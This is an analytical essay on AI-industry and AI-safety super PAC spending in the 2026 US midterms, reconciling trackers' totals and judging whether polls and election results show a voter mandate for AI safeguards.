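Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, quotes Transformer's count on 6 November as $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry and $44.4 million from the other side. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, software collects new FEC filings every six hours from a chosen list of committees with ties to AI, and replaces earlier versions when a committee amends a filing. The tracker covers only federal elections, and its total excludes committees not on the list.

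The $27.9 million is hard to reconcile with other counts of the industry's spending. Using FEC data, CNBC found that Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million by the end of June. A week earlier, the radio station WYSU (2026) reported $23.5 million, citing the research group OpenSecrets. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an independent tracker, already put the network's spending at $26.3 million on 22 June. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED report that the network then spent about $10 million more in the general election. Whichever June figure is right, the final total should be around $35 million or more.

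The June tracker and WIRED are therefore consistent with each other but not with Transformer's total, and the gap seems to be on the Republican side. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts the Democratic arm's spending at $18.8 million, almost the same as Citation Needed's figure, which leaves only about $9 million of Transformer's $27.9 million total for everything else. Citation Needed counts $16.3 million from American Mission, the Republican arm, and $2.5 million from Building the Future, a committee that Leading the Future created late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres.

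Transformer may have added Building the Future to its list too late, which would explain a quarter of the missing money. Gage found that Transformer had recorded $3.2 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, while press reports gave $4.8 million and Citation Needed lists $5.2 million. Building the Future was one of the two committees backing Graham. It is unknown why the rest of the money is missing.

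Transformer's overall total would be about $82 million if it used Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future. Stan reports a similar total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. The dispute over Public First's June spending and differences in which smaller groups each tracker includes could explain the remaining gap. For example, White's tracker includes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in four states.

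Some larger totals in the press include more than AI-related election money. The $250 million in White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) combines both industries, and about $170 million of it came from crypto. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) followed 17 groups and by 12 June had counted more than $237 million raised and $54 million spent.

Public First put its own spending above $63 million. The network's independent expenditures account for $26.4 million of that, and the other $37 million or so would have to be issue advertising, polling, lobbying, grants to other groups and running costs. Bloomberg described the contest as a $110 million fight. Public First's $63 million, Leading the Future's $37.6 million and Build American AI's $10 million campaign for preemption add up to about that amount, although Bloomberg may have reached its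 figure differently.

In March, Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, reported spending $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, and then amended every item to zero. Even a careful count that still used the original report would have been too high by $1 million, a large share of what Public First had spent by then.

### How the safety side caught up

By April, the industry had spent more than twice as much on candidates as the safety side and had far more cash in its super PACs. As late as July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* described groups focused on safety and transparency as "far behind industry fundraising".

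Public First closed much of the spending gap in the second quarter by using money from its nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy between April and June, and the network's spending on candidates rose from $3.6 million to $20.8 million. Leading the Future's spending grew by a similar amount from a higher base, so its lead fell from more than 2 to 1 to about 6 to 5.

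Public First never overtook the industry side on its own. The safety side came out ahead only because other groups joined in, accounting for about $18 million of the $44.4 million. Some were close allies of Public First, such as You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Others were what Gage calls AI populists. Guardrails Alliance, funded by tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by a former Kamala Harris campaign official, attacked candidates they linked to the AI industry. These populist groups want stricter rules than the industry does, but they are mainly concerned with who controls AI, so treating their money as Public First's would be misleading.

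After correcting the industry's total, the pro-safeguards side still leads, but by a smaller margin, $44.4 million to $37.6 million. The industry's total rises to nearly $40 million if it includes Alliance for a Better Future.

The safety side spent much of its money on one race. Fortune (2026) reported that safety groups together spent $19 million supporting Bores in the New York primary, while Leading the Future spent $8 million. In all other races, the safety and populist groups spent about $25 million and Leading the Future spent about $29 million. Public First alone spent about $11 million in those races, so Leading the Future outspent it by more than two and a half to one.

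Leading the Future spent in 50 races, while Public First's independent expenditures cover only 14. Carson told CNBC in July that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60. It may have done more through issue advertising, which the trackers do not count, or it may have changed its plans after losing the expensive race in New York. Either way, Public First's super PACs spent nothing in the races of most politicians who were worried about Leading the Future.

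### Safe seats and unspent money

Both networks spent most of their money in primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending, most of it in races where the outcome was in doubt. This is a sensible way to buy influence in Congress. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary may be hard-fought, and it effectively chooses the member. Relatively few people vote in primaries, so advertising can matter more then than in November.

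Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the same analysis. Adding the primaries brings the total to about $58 million, 5 percent of which is about $3 million. Even if Leading the Future spent all of that $3 million, more than half of its general election money had gone to seats that were not in serious doubt.

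WIRED's final figure of about $10 million, which Stan summarizes as "mostly on safe seats," is consistent with this. The exact share spent on safe seats depends on how one classifies South Carolina, where the network spent the most in the general election. White calls that Senate race competitive, and a Democrat won it. But South Carolina normally elects Republicans, and a forecaster could reasonably have called the seat safe for much of the year. Almost half of the network's general election money may have gone there, although some of the spending on Graham came during her primary runoff.

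Giving to near-certain winners lets a network advertise a high win rate, as Fairshake did after 2024. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it also rewards loyal politicians. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, but this record does little to show whether its money changed any of the results.

Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the industry had spent little in contested races because it had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Another possible reason is that a network that wants friends in both parties risks making enemies if it spends heavily in the races that decide which party controls Congress. The spending figures fit both explanations.

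Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, according to WIRED. (Citation Needed's page lists its remaining cash as zero, which does not fit with the tracker's own figures for money raised and spent.) If its super PACs received about $76 million, they used it roughly as follows:

| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures in primaries | about $28 million | 36% |
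| Independent expenditures in the general election | about $10 million | 13% |
| Left over | just over $20 million | 27% |
| Everything else | about $18 million | 24% |

"Everything else" includes transfers to the network's nonprofit and to state committees, as well as staff, consultants and other costs. Think Big alone had spent $23.1 million by mid-October, at least $4 million more than its independent expenditures.

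Leading the Future's unspent money still has some value to the industry. The group says it is committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and is looking to 2028, and politicians voting on AI bills in 2027 will know the money is there. Public First's super PACs had only about $1.8 million left at the end of September, but its nonprofit may have far more. If the nonprofit raised $100 million and spent $63 million, it would have about $37 million left, which is more than Leading the Future's reported balance. However, the $100 million and $63 million are Public First's own figures, and Anthropic's restriction may cover a good part of what remains.

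### What the comparison leaves out

Meta's committees are the largest omission from the federal totals. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* also used filings from Texas and Illinois, and by 22 June it had found $1.9 million of spending by Meta's groups on state races there. Two more Meta committees, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and META California with $20 million, had not yet spent anything. Their combined $65 million was nearly as much as Leading the Future's super PACs had raised in total. If Meta spent that money on state races, Transformer's count would not include it.

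Leading the Future also works at the state level. In early 2026 it sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee, and it has funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. In May it endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states and planned to support them through "paid awareness campaigns" by Build American AI. These are issue advertisements whose cost is not public.

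Public First has spent money in similar ways. It endorsed Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee with an issue advertisement that cost at least $100,000. It also gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that spent $621,000 on advertising against Saikat Chakrabarti. Chakrabarti was running for the same San Francisco House seat as Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law. FEC filings record that advertising as Abundant Future's, so Public First's $26.4 million does not include it.

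Some of the promised money may never have reached an election. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, was supposed to bring $100 million to the industry's side. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending on federal elections. The group does not have to disclose any other spending until it files its annual report with the IRS.

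These gaps make it impossible to say which network spent more on politics overall. Leading the Future's super PACs used about $56 million of the money they received, less than the $63 million that Public First says it spent. But if Leading the Future and its affiliates collected the $140 million they claimed and kept $20 million, they spent about $120 million, nearly twice as much as Public First.

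## The case for answering industry money with money

The argument for a counterweight to Leading the Future starts with how little money is in American politics. In 2018, candidates, parties, political committees and small donors together spent about $5 billion on elections, while Americans spent $12 billion on almonds. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has puzzled over this comparison since 2019. The oil industry makes about $500 billion a year and has strong opinions about energy policy, so it is odd that it doesn't spend far more on electing its allies. As long as industries like oil hold back, a donor who spends heavily on a single issue may face almost no competition.

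### Why a modest sum can move Congress

Most political committees buy access by giving to incumbents who are certain to win and to both candidates in close races. Alexander imagines a group called Americans for Innovative Toilets that once gave a congressman $3,295. When a bill on toilet regulation comes up, the congressman takes that group's call first and listens longest. The big partisan committees have much more money, but they only want their party to win, so they don't push candidates towards any particular position.

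AIPAC was the exception, because it would spend millions to defeat a member of Congress who opposed it. In 2024 it raised more than four times as much as the real estate group that usually ranks second. Fairshake then used the same method with more money, and its opponents in the crypto debate had no comparable fund.

Alexander expected the AI industry to repeat this success. He put Leading the Future's initial funding at $200 million, about twice what the network announced, and pointed out that even this equaled only 2 percent of the almond market. When politics is this cheap, one or two billionaires can distort it, but one or two others can afford to oppose them, and perhaps so can a committed group of ordinary well-off people.

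Alexander admits he still doesn't know why the oil, firearms and defence industries never tried what crypto did. One possible answer is that political money buys less than Fairshake's record suggests. Leading the Future would then be less dangerous than it looks, and a fund to oppose it would be less useful. But politicians who fear Leading the Future's money will act on that fear whether or not it is justified, so a visible opposing fund could reassure them even if neither fund can swing many elections.

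### What the founders and donors say

In their network's founding statement, quoted in Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), Carson and Stewart said they would counterbalance "anti-safeguard super PACs". Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000, told Transformer that he was worried about the AI industry's political spending and wanted "to counteract as much of that as I can". He said Leading the Future in particular had motivated him. Anthropic wrote in February that there were few organised efforts to mobilise people who understood what was at stake, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

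The founders also believe the public is on their side. In a June 2026 press release quoted by Axios, Stewart said that protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues". Carson expects voters' worries about jobs and children's safety to push Congress into regulating AI eventually. In the same release, he said the political risk for leaders was no longer in championing AI safety but in "ignoring the public demand for safeguards".

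This last claim is in tension with the case for a super PAC, because politicians who back safeguards don't need much protection if ignoring voters is already riskier than annoying the industry. Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth-led advocacy group Encode, comes close to this view. In an interview that Qureshi summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, she wasn't worried about the $125 million that Leading the Future had raised, and argued that lobbying against AI regulation was backfiring.

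Carson's two claims are compatible if voters want safeguards but seldom vote on the issue. Politicians could then safely ignore those voters' wishes unless somebody made the issue matter in elections. The case for spending therefore depends largely on how much weight people give AI regulation when they vote.

### Diminishing returns

The blogger Daniel Eth made the most detailed case for Public First soon after the network launched. He had previously concluded that the AI industry would achieve "approximate political dominance", as crypto had, but Public First changed his mind. He thought it could compete with its rival on less money, and that the two networks' spending might even leave supporters of regulation better off overall.

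Part of his reasoning is that each extra dollar in politics buys less than the one before. In a primary, early ads make voters aware of a candidate, while later ads have to persuade people who already know the candidate, which is harder. Networks also tend to fund the races they care about most first.

Diminishing returns to political spending could help the smaller side. As a toy example, suppose the effect of spending grows with its square root. A side that spends $50 million would then get √(50/100), or about 71 percent, of the effect its opponent gets from $100 million.

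| Spending | Effect, compared with $100 million |
|---|---|
| $25 million | 50% |
| $50 million | 71% |
| $75 million | 87% |
| $100 million | 100% |

The square root is an assumption, and the real curve could be flatter or steeper. The table also treats each network's money as a single pot, whereas returns diminish mainly within each race. Suppose the industry spends $100 million equally on 50 races, or $2 million on each. A rival with $50 million has 71 percent of the industry's effect if it spends $1 million on each of the 50 races. If it instead spends $2 million on each of 25 races, it has half the industry's effect, and diminishing returns give it no advantage.

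This matters because Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on 50 races, while Public First spent $26.4 million on only 14. If a network divides a total of *S* equally among *n* races, its combined effect under the same assumption is √(*nS*). By that formula, Public First had about 44 percent of Leading the Future's effect, compared with 84 percent if each network's spending is treated as a single sum. The 44 percent figure is probably too low, because the formula counts safe seats the same as close ones and Leading the Future spent heavily on safe seats. But the comparison does show that a smaller fund has to spread its money across races to get the benefit that Eth described.

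Safety groups did the opposite in the New York primary. They spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, who lost, against $8 million from Leading the Future. On the square-root assumption, the extra $11 million would have had about seven times as much effect if split evenly among 11 other races. The groups had a symbolic reason to concentrate their money. Bores was the industry's first target, and Alexander had argued on the day Bores entered the race that a large stream of money from supporters of AI safety might show that their side could hold its own. But diminishing returns made this an expensive way to show strength.

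### Narrow aims and the value of surprise

Eth also expected Leading the Future to weaken itself by taking on too many issues. It would probably clash with people who didn't want data centres near their homes, push for more energy production, and take up other causes that were profitable for AI companies but unrelated to AI's dangers. Public First could avoid these fights and concentrate on transparency and safeguards.

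Events supported this prediction. Leading the Future had a committee for candidates who favoured data centres in a year when voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Public First had no such unpopular cause to defend. But its narrow agenda also left out data centres, the AI issue voters cared about most. Anthropic's summary of the group's policies does not mention them.

Eth argued that heavy spending in support of AI safeguards would surprise politicians. They had always known that large AI companies could spend a great deal on elections, and had presumably allowed for it, but they did not expect serious money on the other side. If Public First spent $50 million against $100 million, Eth thought politicians would be more struck by how much the smaller side had raised than by how far behind it was.

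This is plausible, but it can only work once, because in 2028 politicians will expect both sides to have money and will compare how they use it. The effect also requires politicians to believe that the money is available for campaigns, and Anthropic gave them reason to doubt this in April 2026, when it revealed the restriction on its gift.

### What politicians privately think

According to Eth, most politicians probably already lean towards Public First's position. They share many of the public's instincts, they generally like to represent their constituents, and many are tired of technology companies that resist any accountability. On this view, Public First only has to make it politically safe for them to do what they already want.

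Politicians' private opinions are hard to find out, but their public positions fit this view fairly well. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) drew on a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. The average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

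Carson's description of Congress suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that many members may have no settled view of advanced AI. He told Roll Call that members are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues" and rely on their staff to understand technology. Such members might be easy for Public First to win over, but just as easy for the industry.

### What the polls measure

Eth wrote that "basically every poll" shows that both Republicans and Democrats distrust AI and want more regulation. He accused the industry of using "truly bonkers" methods to get the opposite result. In a podcast interview listed on Audible as *Brad Carson*, Carson argues that AI, unlike electricity or the car, has been unpopular from the start, and that this has united sceptics in both parties.

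The table below lists polls that people on various sides have cited. The AI Policy Institute's figures come from Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026), Gallup's from Newsweek, and Pew's from Pew Research Center (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports NBC's October poll, and Gage gives the exit poll figure. The last two rows come from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) and NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

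| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed pollster, cited by Anthropic in February 2026 | Whether the government does enough to regulate the use of AI | 69% of Americans said "not doing enough" |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | About 10 to 1 for standards |
| Gallup, May 2026 | An AI data centre in one's own community | 7 in 10 Americans opposed |
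| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Which party one agrees with on AI policy | 51% of adults said neither |
| NBC News, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% of voters said AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | The role of AI and data centres in one's vote | 56% of voters said a crucial or major factor |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove one's vote | 1% of respondents said AI |
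| Hart Research for Climate Power, November 2026 | Which party has the advantage on AI data centres | Democrats led by 21 points among battleground voters |

Several of these pollsters or their clients have an interest in the result. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, Climate Power is a climate advocacy group, and Cygnal works for Republicans. Anthropic, Herd, Reason and Mills give no sample sizes for the figures they quote. But the general finding doesn't depend on any one sponsor. Gallup, which has no stake in the matter, found strong opposition to data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities.

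The bigger problem is that the polls on regulation don't cover the choice that divides the two networks. Leading the Future says it wants national rules, so a respondent who prefers mandatory standards to no regulation could agree with either side. A more useful question would be whether Congress should override state AI laws in exchange for a weaker national standard, with both options described fairly.

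Pew's figure is encouraging for a network that supports both parties, because it suggests that the public doesn't yet favor either party on AI policy. But it could also mean that half the country has no firm opinion on the subject, and people with weak opinions are unlikely to vote against a politician for disagreeing with them.

### Whether support for regulation decides votes

Political scientists call an issue salient when voters have it in mind as they choose a candidate. Eth argues that spending by both networks makes AI more salient because a fight between two large super PACs attracts news coverage. In Eth's view, more people then vote on the issue, and politicians pay more attention to what the public wants. Anthropic similarly described its July gift to Public First Action as one way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

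Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) provides some evidence for this effect. It reported in June that the industry's groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters while trying to influence the debate. But much of the attention probably had little to do with super PACs. Companies were building data centres near people's homes, and Reason names higher electricity prices as voters' main concern about the data centres.

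It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. In the exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI a major factor, but they could say the same of inflation, health care and immigration. In the October poll, respondents could name only one issue as the most important, and 3 percent named AI. That figure gives a better idea of how many voters might have put AI first.

Three percent could still matter. A commenter on Herd's post cited a poll in which only 7 percent of voters named immigration as their top issue and 4 percent named foreign policy. Suppose that 3 percent of voters decide entirely on AI, that they would otherwise split evenly, and that they prefer the candidate who supports safeguards by 3 to 1. That candidate's margin improves by 1.5 percentage points, or by half a point using Cygnal's figure of 1 percent. Either gain could decide a very close race, but only if the candidates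 disagree about AI and voters know it.

The election results are inconclusive. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had booster scores. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and we can't tell whether boosters were more likely to lose without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. Campaigns may also have used the message most in districts that were harder to win.

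Few people seem to have voted mainly on AI, though more did than in 2024. This supports the case for a counterweight more than Carson's rhetoric implies. If voters reliably punished politicians who opposed safeguards, Public First would be wasting its donors' money. When public support for safeguards is broad but weak, industry spending can overcome it, but groups like Public First also have support they can build on.

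### Whether the results are a mandate

Stan reported that Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This implies that voters had expressed a view on AI regulation. But Political Bytes (2026) reported in February that advertisements from both AI networks rarely mentioned AI and focused on subjects such as immigration and health care. In Illinois, for example, the advertisements praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

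A vote won by an advertisement about health insurance isn't evidence of what the voter thinks about AI. This was no problem for Fairshake, which wanted to influence politicians and didn't claim to speak for the public, but it is more of a problem for a group whose argument depends on public support.

Public First's supporters could reply that its mandate comes from the polls, and that its ads only protect politicians who want to follow them. This position is consistent and close to Eth's. But it means that a win based on health care ads adds no evidence of what voters want beyond the polls, so Public First should not cite its wins as proof.

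Some of the network's advertising addressed AI directly. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes the network's first advertisement in Tennessee, which promoted two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, one on children's safety online and one on a national framework for AI. Winning an election with advertisements like this would be better evidence of support for AI rules, though not for every policy on Public First's list.

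Candidates' own advertising provides a stronger claim to a mandate. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats and their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, but it wants Democrats to campaign on this message, so it has a reason to present it as a success. Reason reported that operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centres were performing poorly.

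Even if these advertisements worked, most were about living costs, data centres or corruption. A voter who opposes a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills has not endorsed rules about how AI companies test their models. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a panel, which Mills covered, that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing too fast and that they were losing control of it.

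Politicians may still act on the idea of a mandate. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's former press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028 (Spicer, 2026). If enough Republicans agree with him, Congress could move towards safeguards even if no one has shown that voters demanded them.

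In 2028, Public First could run advertisements about AI safety in some districts and about other subjects in similar ones. Comparing the results would give better evidence of whether AI safety can win votes or whether the group still has to campaign on other issues.

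## The case for campaigning against candidates who take AI industry money

While Public First tried to make it safer for politicians to support AI safeguards, two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make the AI industry's support a liability for candidates. They ran advertisements against candidates whom the industry had helped or who had voted its way, and they wanted Democrats to become the party that stands up to AI companies. Gage reports that all 11 candidates these AI populist groups opposed in the general election lost.

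### Who founded and funds the groups

Guardrails Alliance launched on 18 June 2026 with $5 million from tech employees, labour unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). The progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix lead it. Thomas said at the launch that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector", Blavity reported. Gage lists its backers as AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.

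Guardrails had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). That figure covers both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), so the public may not be able to trace all of it.

Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy started Tomorrow Together in September. Flaherty had run digital strategy for President Joe Biden and then worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Ganapathy had been communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders. Gage also names Democratic donors among the two groups' backers, who presumably supplied most of Tomorrow Together's money.

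### How they chose targets

Guardrails targeted candidates with industry support. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported on 7 October that the group's first general election campaign was a $1.2 million purchase of online and streaming ads against Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana; Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona; and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. Leading the Future had backed all three.

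Tomorrow Together chose its targets by their votes. It spent its first $4 million against four House Republicans in close races who had supported the failed 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). But that measure was part of Donald Trump's tax bill, which almost every House Republican voted for. The vote gave Tomorrow Together something to attack, but these four differed from their colleagues mainly in having close races.

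Guardrails targeted Gomez because of the industry's help, not over the tax bill, which no House Democrat voted for. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus defended Gomez as a supporter of AI safeguards. Common Dreams quoted McGlynn, a critic of the industry's political spending, arguing that a candidate who claims to want regulation but takes money from people who want none has "lost credibility".

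This is a little unfair to candidates because they can't refuse a super PAC's help, though they can disavow it. In April, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations asked Gomez and four other House Democrats to do so in *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026). The four included Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, whom Public First Action had praised in an issue advertisement. Public First treated him as an ally worth encouraging, but the coalition wanted him to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement.

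### What the advertisements said

Tomorrow Together's ads were about AI. Some warned that chatbots could "groom" and manipulate children, and criticised the Republican for trying to block state safety laws. Others linked the 2025 vote to data centres, job losses and "the end of the world". They ended with the line "Lining their pockets, emptying yours."

Public First's super PACs mostly avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) compares two of the network's ads in Texas, one for a Republican and one for a Democrat. The ads took opposite positions on Trump, and neither mentioned AI. Flaherty and Ganapathy took a bigger risk by campaigning on AI itself, but a win would give them better evidence of what voters think.

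They had some reason to expect it to work. The group's polling found bans on state AI rules even less popular than new data centres, and Ganapathy said the Republicans were on the wrong side of "an 80-20 issue". A private poll by a group promoting its own campaign is weak evidence, but David Shor, a Democratic analyst at Blue Rose Research, also saw a sharp rise in fears of catastrophe. He predicted "enormous dividends" for the first politicians who could talk about AI in a "sci-fi register".

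### Why they disagree with Public First

Gage writes that the populists' main concern is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. Public First is more worried that advanced AI could be catastrophic whoever owns it. It wants both parties to take responsibility for preventing that, so it paid for a $15 million project to persuade conservatives. Thomas told Curi that Republican leaders were "on the other side of the majority of Americans on AI" and that Democrats should "boldly" fill that gap.

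The populist strategy could also cancel out the effect of the industry's spending. Leading the Future's ads may win a candidate some votes, but the candidate may lose others if opponents can tell voters that AI investors paid for the ads. Once the losses match the gains, a sensible candidate would rather the industry stayed away, no matter how much money it has.

Public First has to help its allies in every race where it wants them to feel safe, while the populists need only enough visible defeats to make industry support look dangerous. They can also do this fairly cheaply. Guardrails' first purchase averaged $400,000 per candidate, while American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $590,428 supporting Flint alone, according to Stan.

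### Eleven defeats, ten candidates

*Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together added two Republican senators to its targets in late October, with $2.5 million of ads against Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Guardrails also added Husted to its targets, along with Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate in North Carolina. Both groups announced budgets for batches of candidates, so the table gives each candidate's batch.

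| Candidate | Race | Party | Opposed by | Announced spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Husted | Ohio, Senate | Republican | Both groups | Part of $2.5 million, plus Guardrails' own spending |
| Roger Marshall | Kansas, Senate | Republican | Tomorrow Together | Part of $2.5 million |
| Tom Barrett | Michigan 7th, House | Republican | Tomorrow Together | Part of $4 million |
| Rob Bresnahan | Pennsylvania 8th, House | Republican | Tomorrow Together | Part of $4 million |
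| Juan Ciscomani | Arizona 6th, House | Republican | Tomorrow Together | Part of $4 million |
| Derrick Van Orden | Wisconsin 3rd, House | Republican | Tomorrow Together | Part of $4 million |
| Jay Feely | Arizona 1st, House | Republican | Guardrails | Part of $1.2 million |
| Aaron Flint | Montana 1st, House | Republican | Guardrails | Part of $1.2 million |
| Jimmy Gomez | California 34th, House | Democrat | Guardrails | Part of $1.2 million |
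| Laurie Buckhout | North Carolina 1st, House | Republican | Guardrails | Separate from the $1.2 million |

Only Husted is on both lists, so the "11 for 11" counts his defeat twice. The groups opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans. The announced budgets total $7.7 million.

The count also leaves out primaries. Guardrails began its work in the New York primary, where Leading the Future was spending against Alex Bores, who lost.

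### What the defeats prove

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races were at risk of losing whether or not anyone attacked them over AI. If each of the nine Republicans had a 90 percent chance of losing without either group's involvement, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance each, all nine would lose about 13 percent of the time. The true figures would be higher, because a national wave affects all the races together.

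The groups also chose their targets late. Tomorrow Together announced its House ads three weeks before the election and its Senate ads eleven days before, when polls already showed which Republicans were struggling. Its four House targets had all won by less than four percentage points in 2024. Leading the Future built up its record by backing candidates who were almost certain to win, and a group can get a perfect record in much the same way by attacking vulnerable candidates in a bad year for their party.

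Republicans whom neither group targeted also lost. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands, including Husted's and Marshall's. Susan Collins lost in Maine, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Darline Graham in South Carolina.

A closer comparison is between Bresnahan and Ryan Mackenzie, first-term Republicans from neighbouring House districts in Pennsylvania who had both won narrowly in 2024. Tomorrow Together attacked Bresnahan but not Mackenzie, and both lost. The comparison is imperfect because Public First supported Mackenzie's opponent. But most of the Republicans Public First supported also lost, so Republicans tended to lose whichever side of the AI fight supported them.

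Marshall's loss is harder to explain by saying he was an easy target, because Kansas had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1932. But Democrats also won the Senate race in South Carolina, where neither group campaigned against Graham.

Tomorrow Together spent at most $2.5 million in Ohio, too little to have done much in the 2026 race, in which Sherrod Brown beat Husted. Fairshake had spent $40 million there to defeat Brown in 2024. Voters would have heard Tomorrow Together's message anyway, since Brown was already calling Husted "the face of data centers", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

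A better test would measure how far each targeted Republican's margin moved from 2024 to 2026 and subtract the average movement in similar districts that neither group entered. The result would probably still be inconclusive, because late ads are unlikely to move a race by more than one point. If local factors typically shift a district's result by 4 points in either direction, the average for nine races is uncertain by about 1.3 points (4 divided by the square root of 9), which is larger than the likely effect of the ads.

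Flaherty called the House campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy". The group would need a control group to learn much from it. In 2028, it could list similar districts, run its ads in a randomly chosen half, and compare the results.

### Gomez and the Democratic wave

Gomez's defeat is the most useful evidence for the populists, because a Democratic wave cannot explain it. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to November regardless of party, and Gomez lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. In *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, organisers at the progressive group Make the Road Action, include Gomez among the defeated Democrats who "cozied up to Big Tech".

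But Gomez was vulnerable to challengers from the left before any AI super PAC existed. In 2022 he beat one by less than three points. Industry support may have decided the result in 2026, or voters in a very liberal district may have wanted someone further left.

Other Democrats warned that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. That could easily happen in a swing district, though not in Gomez's, where no Republican was on the November ballot. Guardrails would therefore do well to limit its attacks on Democrats to primaries and safe seats like his.

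### Whether industry support became a liability

More broadly, the groups claim that the AI industry's support now hurts the candidates who receive it. Curi reported that Thomas proposed a test before the election: candidates who took industry money and opposed real regulation would have to lose, and people would have to see those choices as a central reason for their defeat.

Much of the first half of the prediction came true. According to White, most of the money from crypto and AI super PACs in competitive races went to losing candidates. But Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat backed by Leading the Future, won a seat that was not safe, which suggests that a candidate could survive the group's support in a good year for their party.

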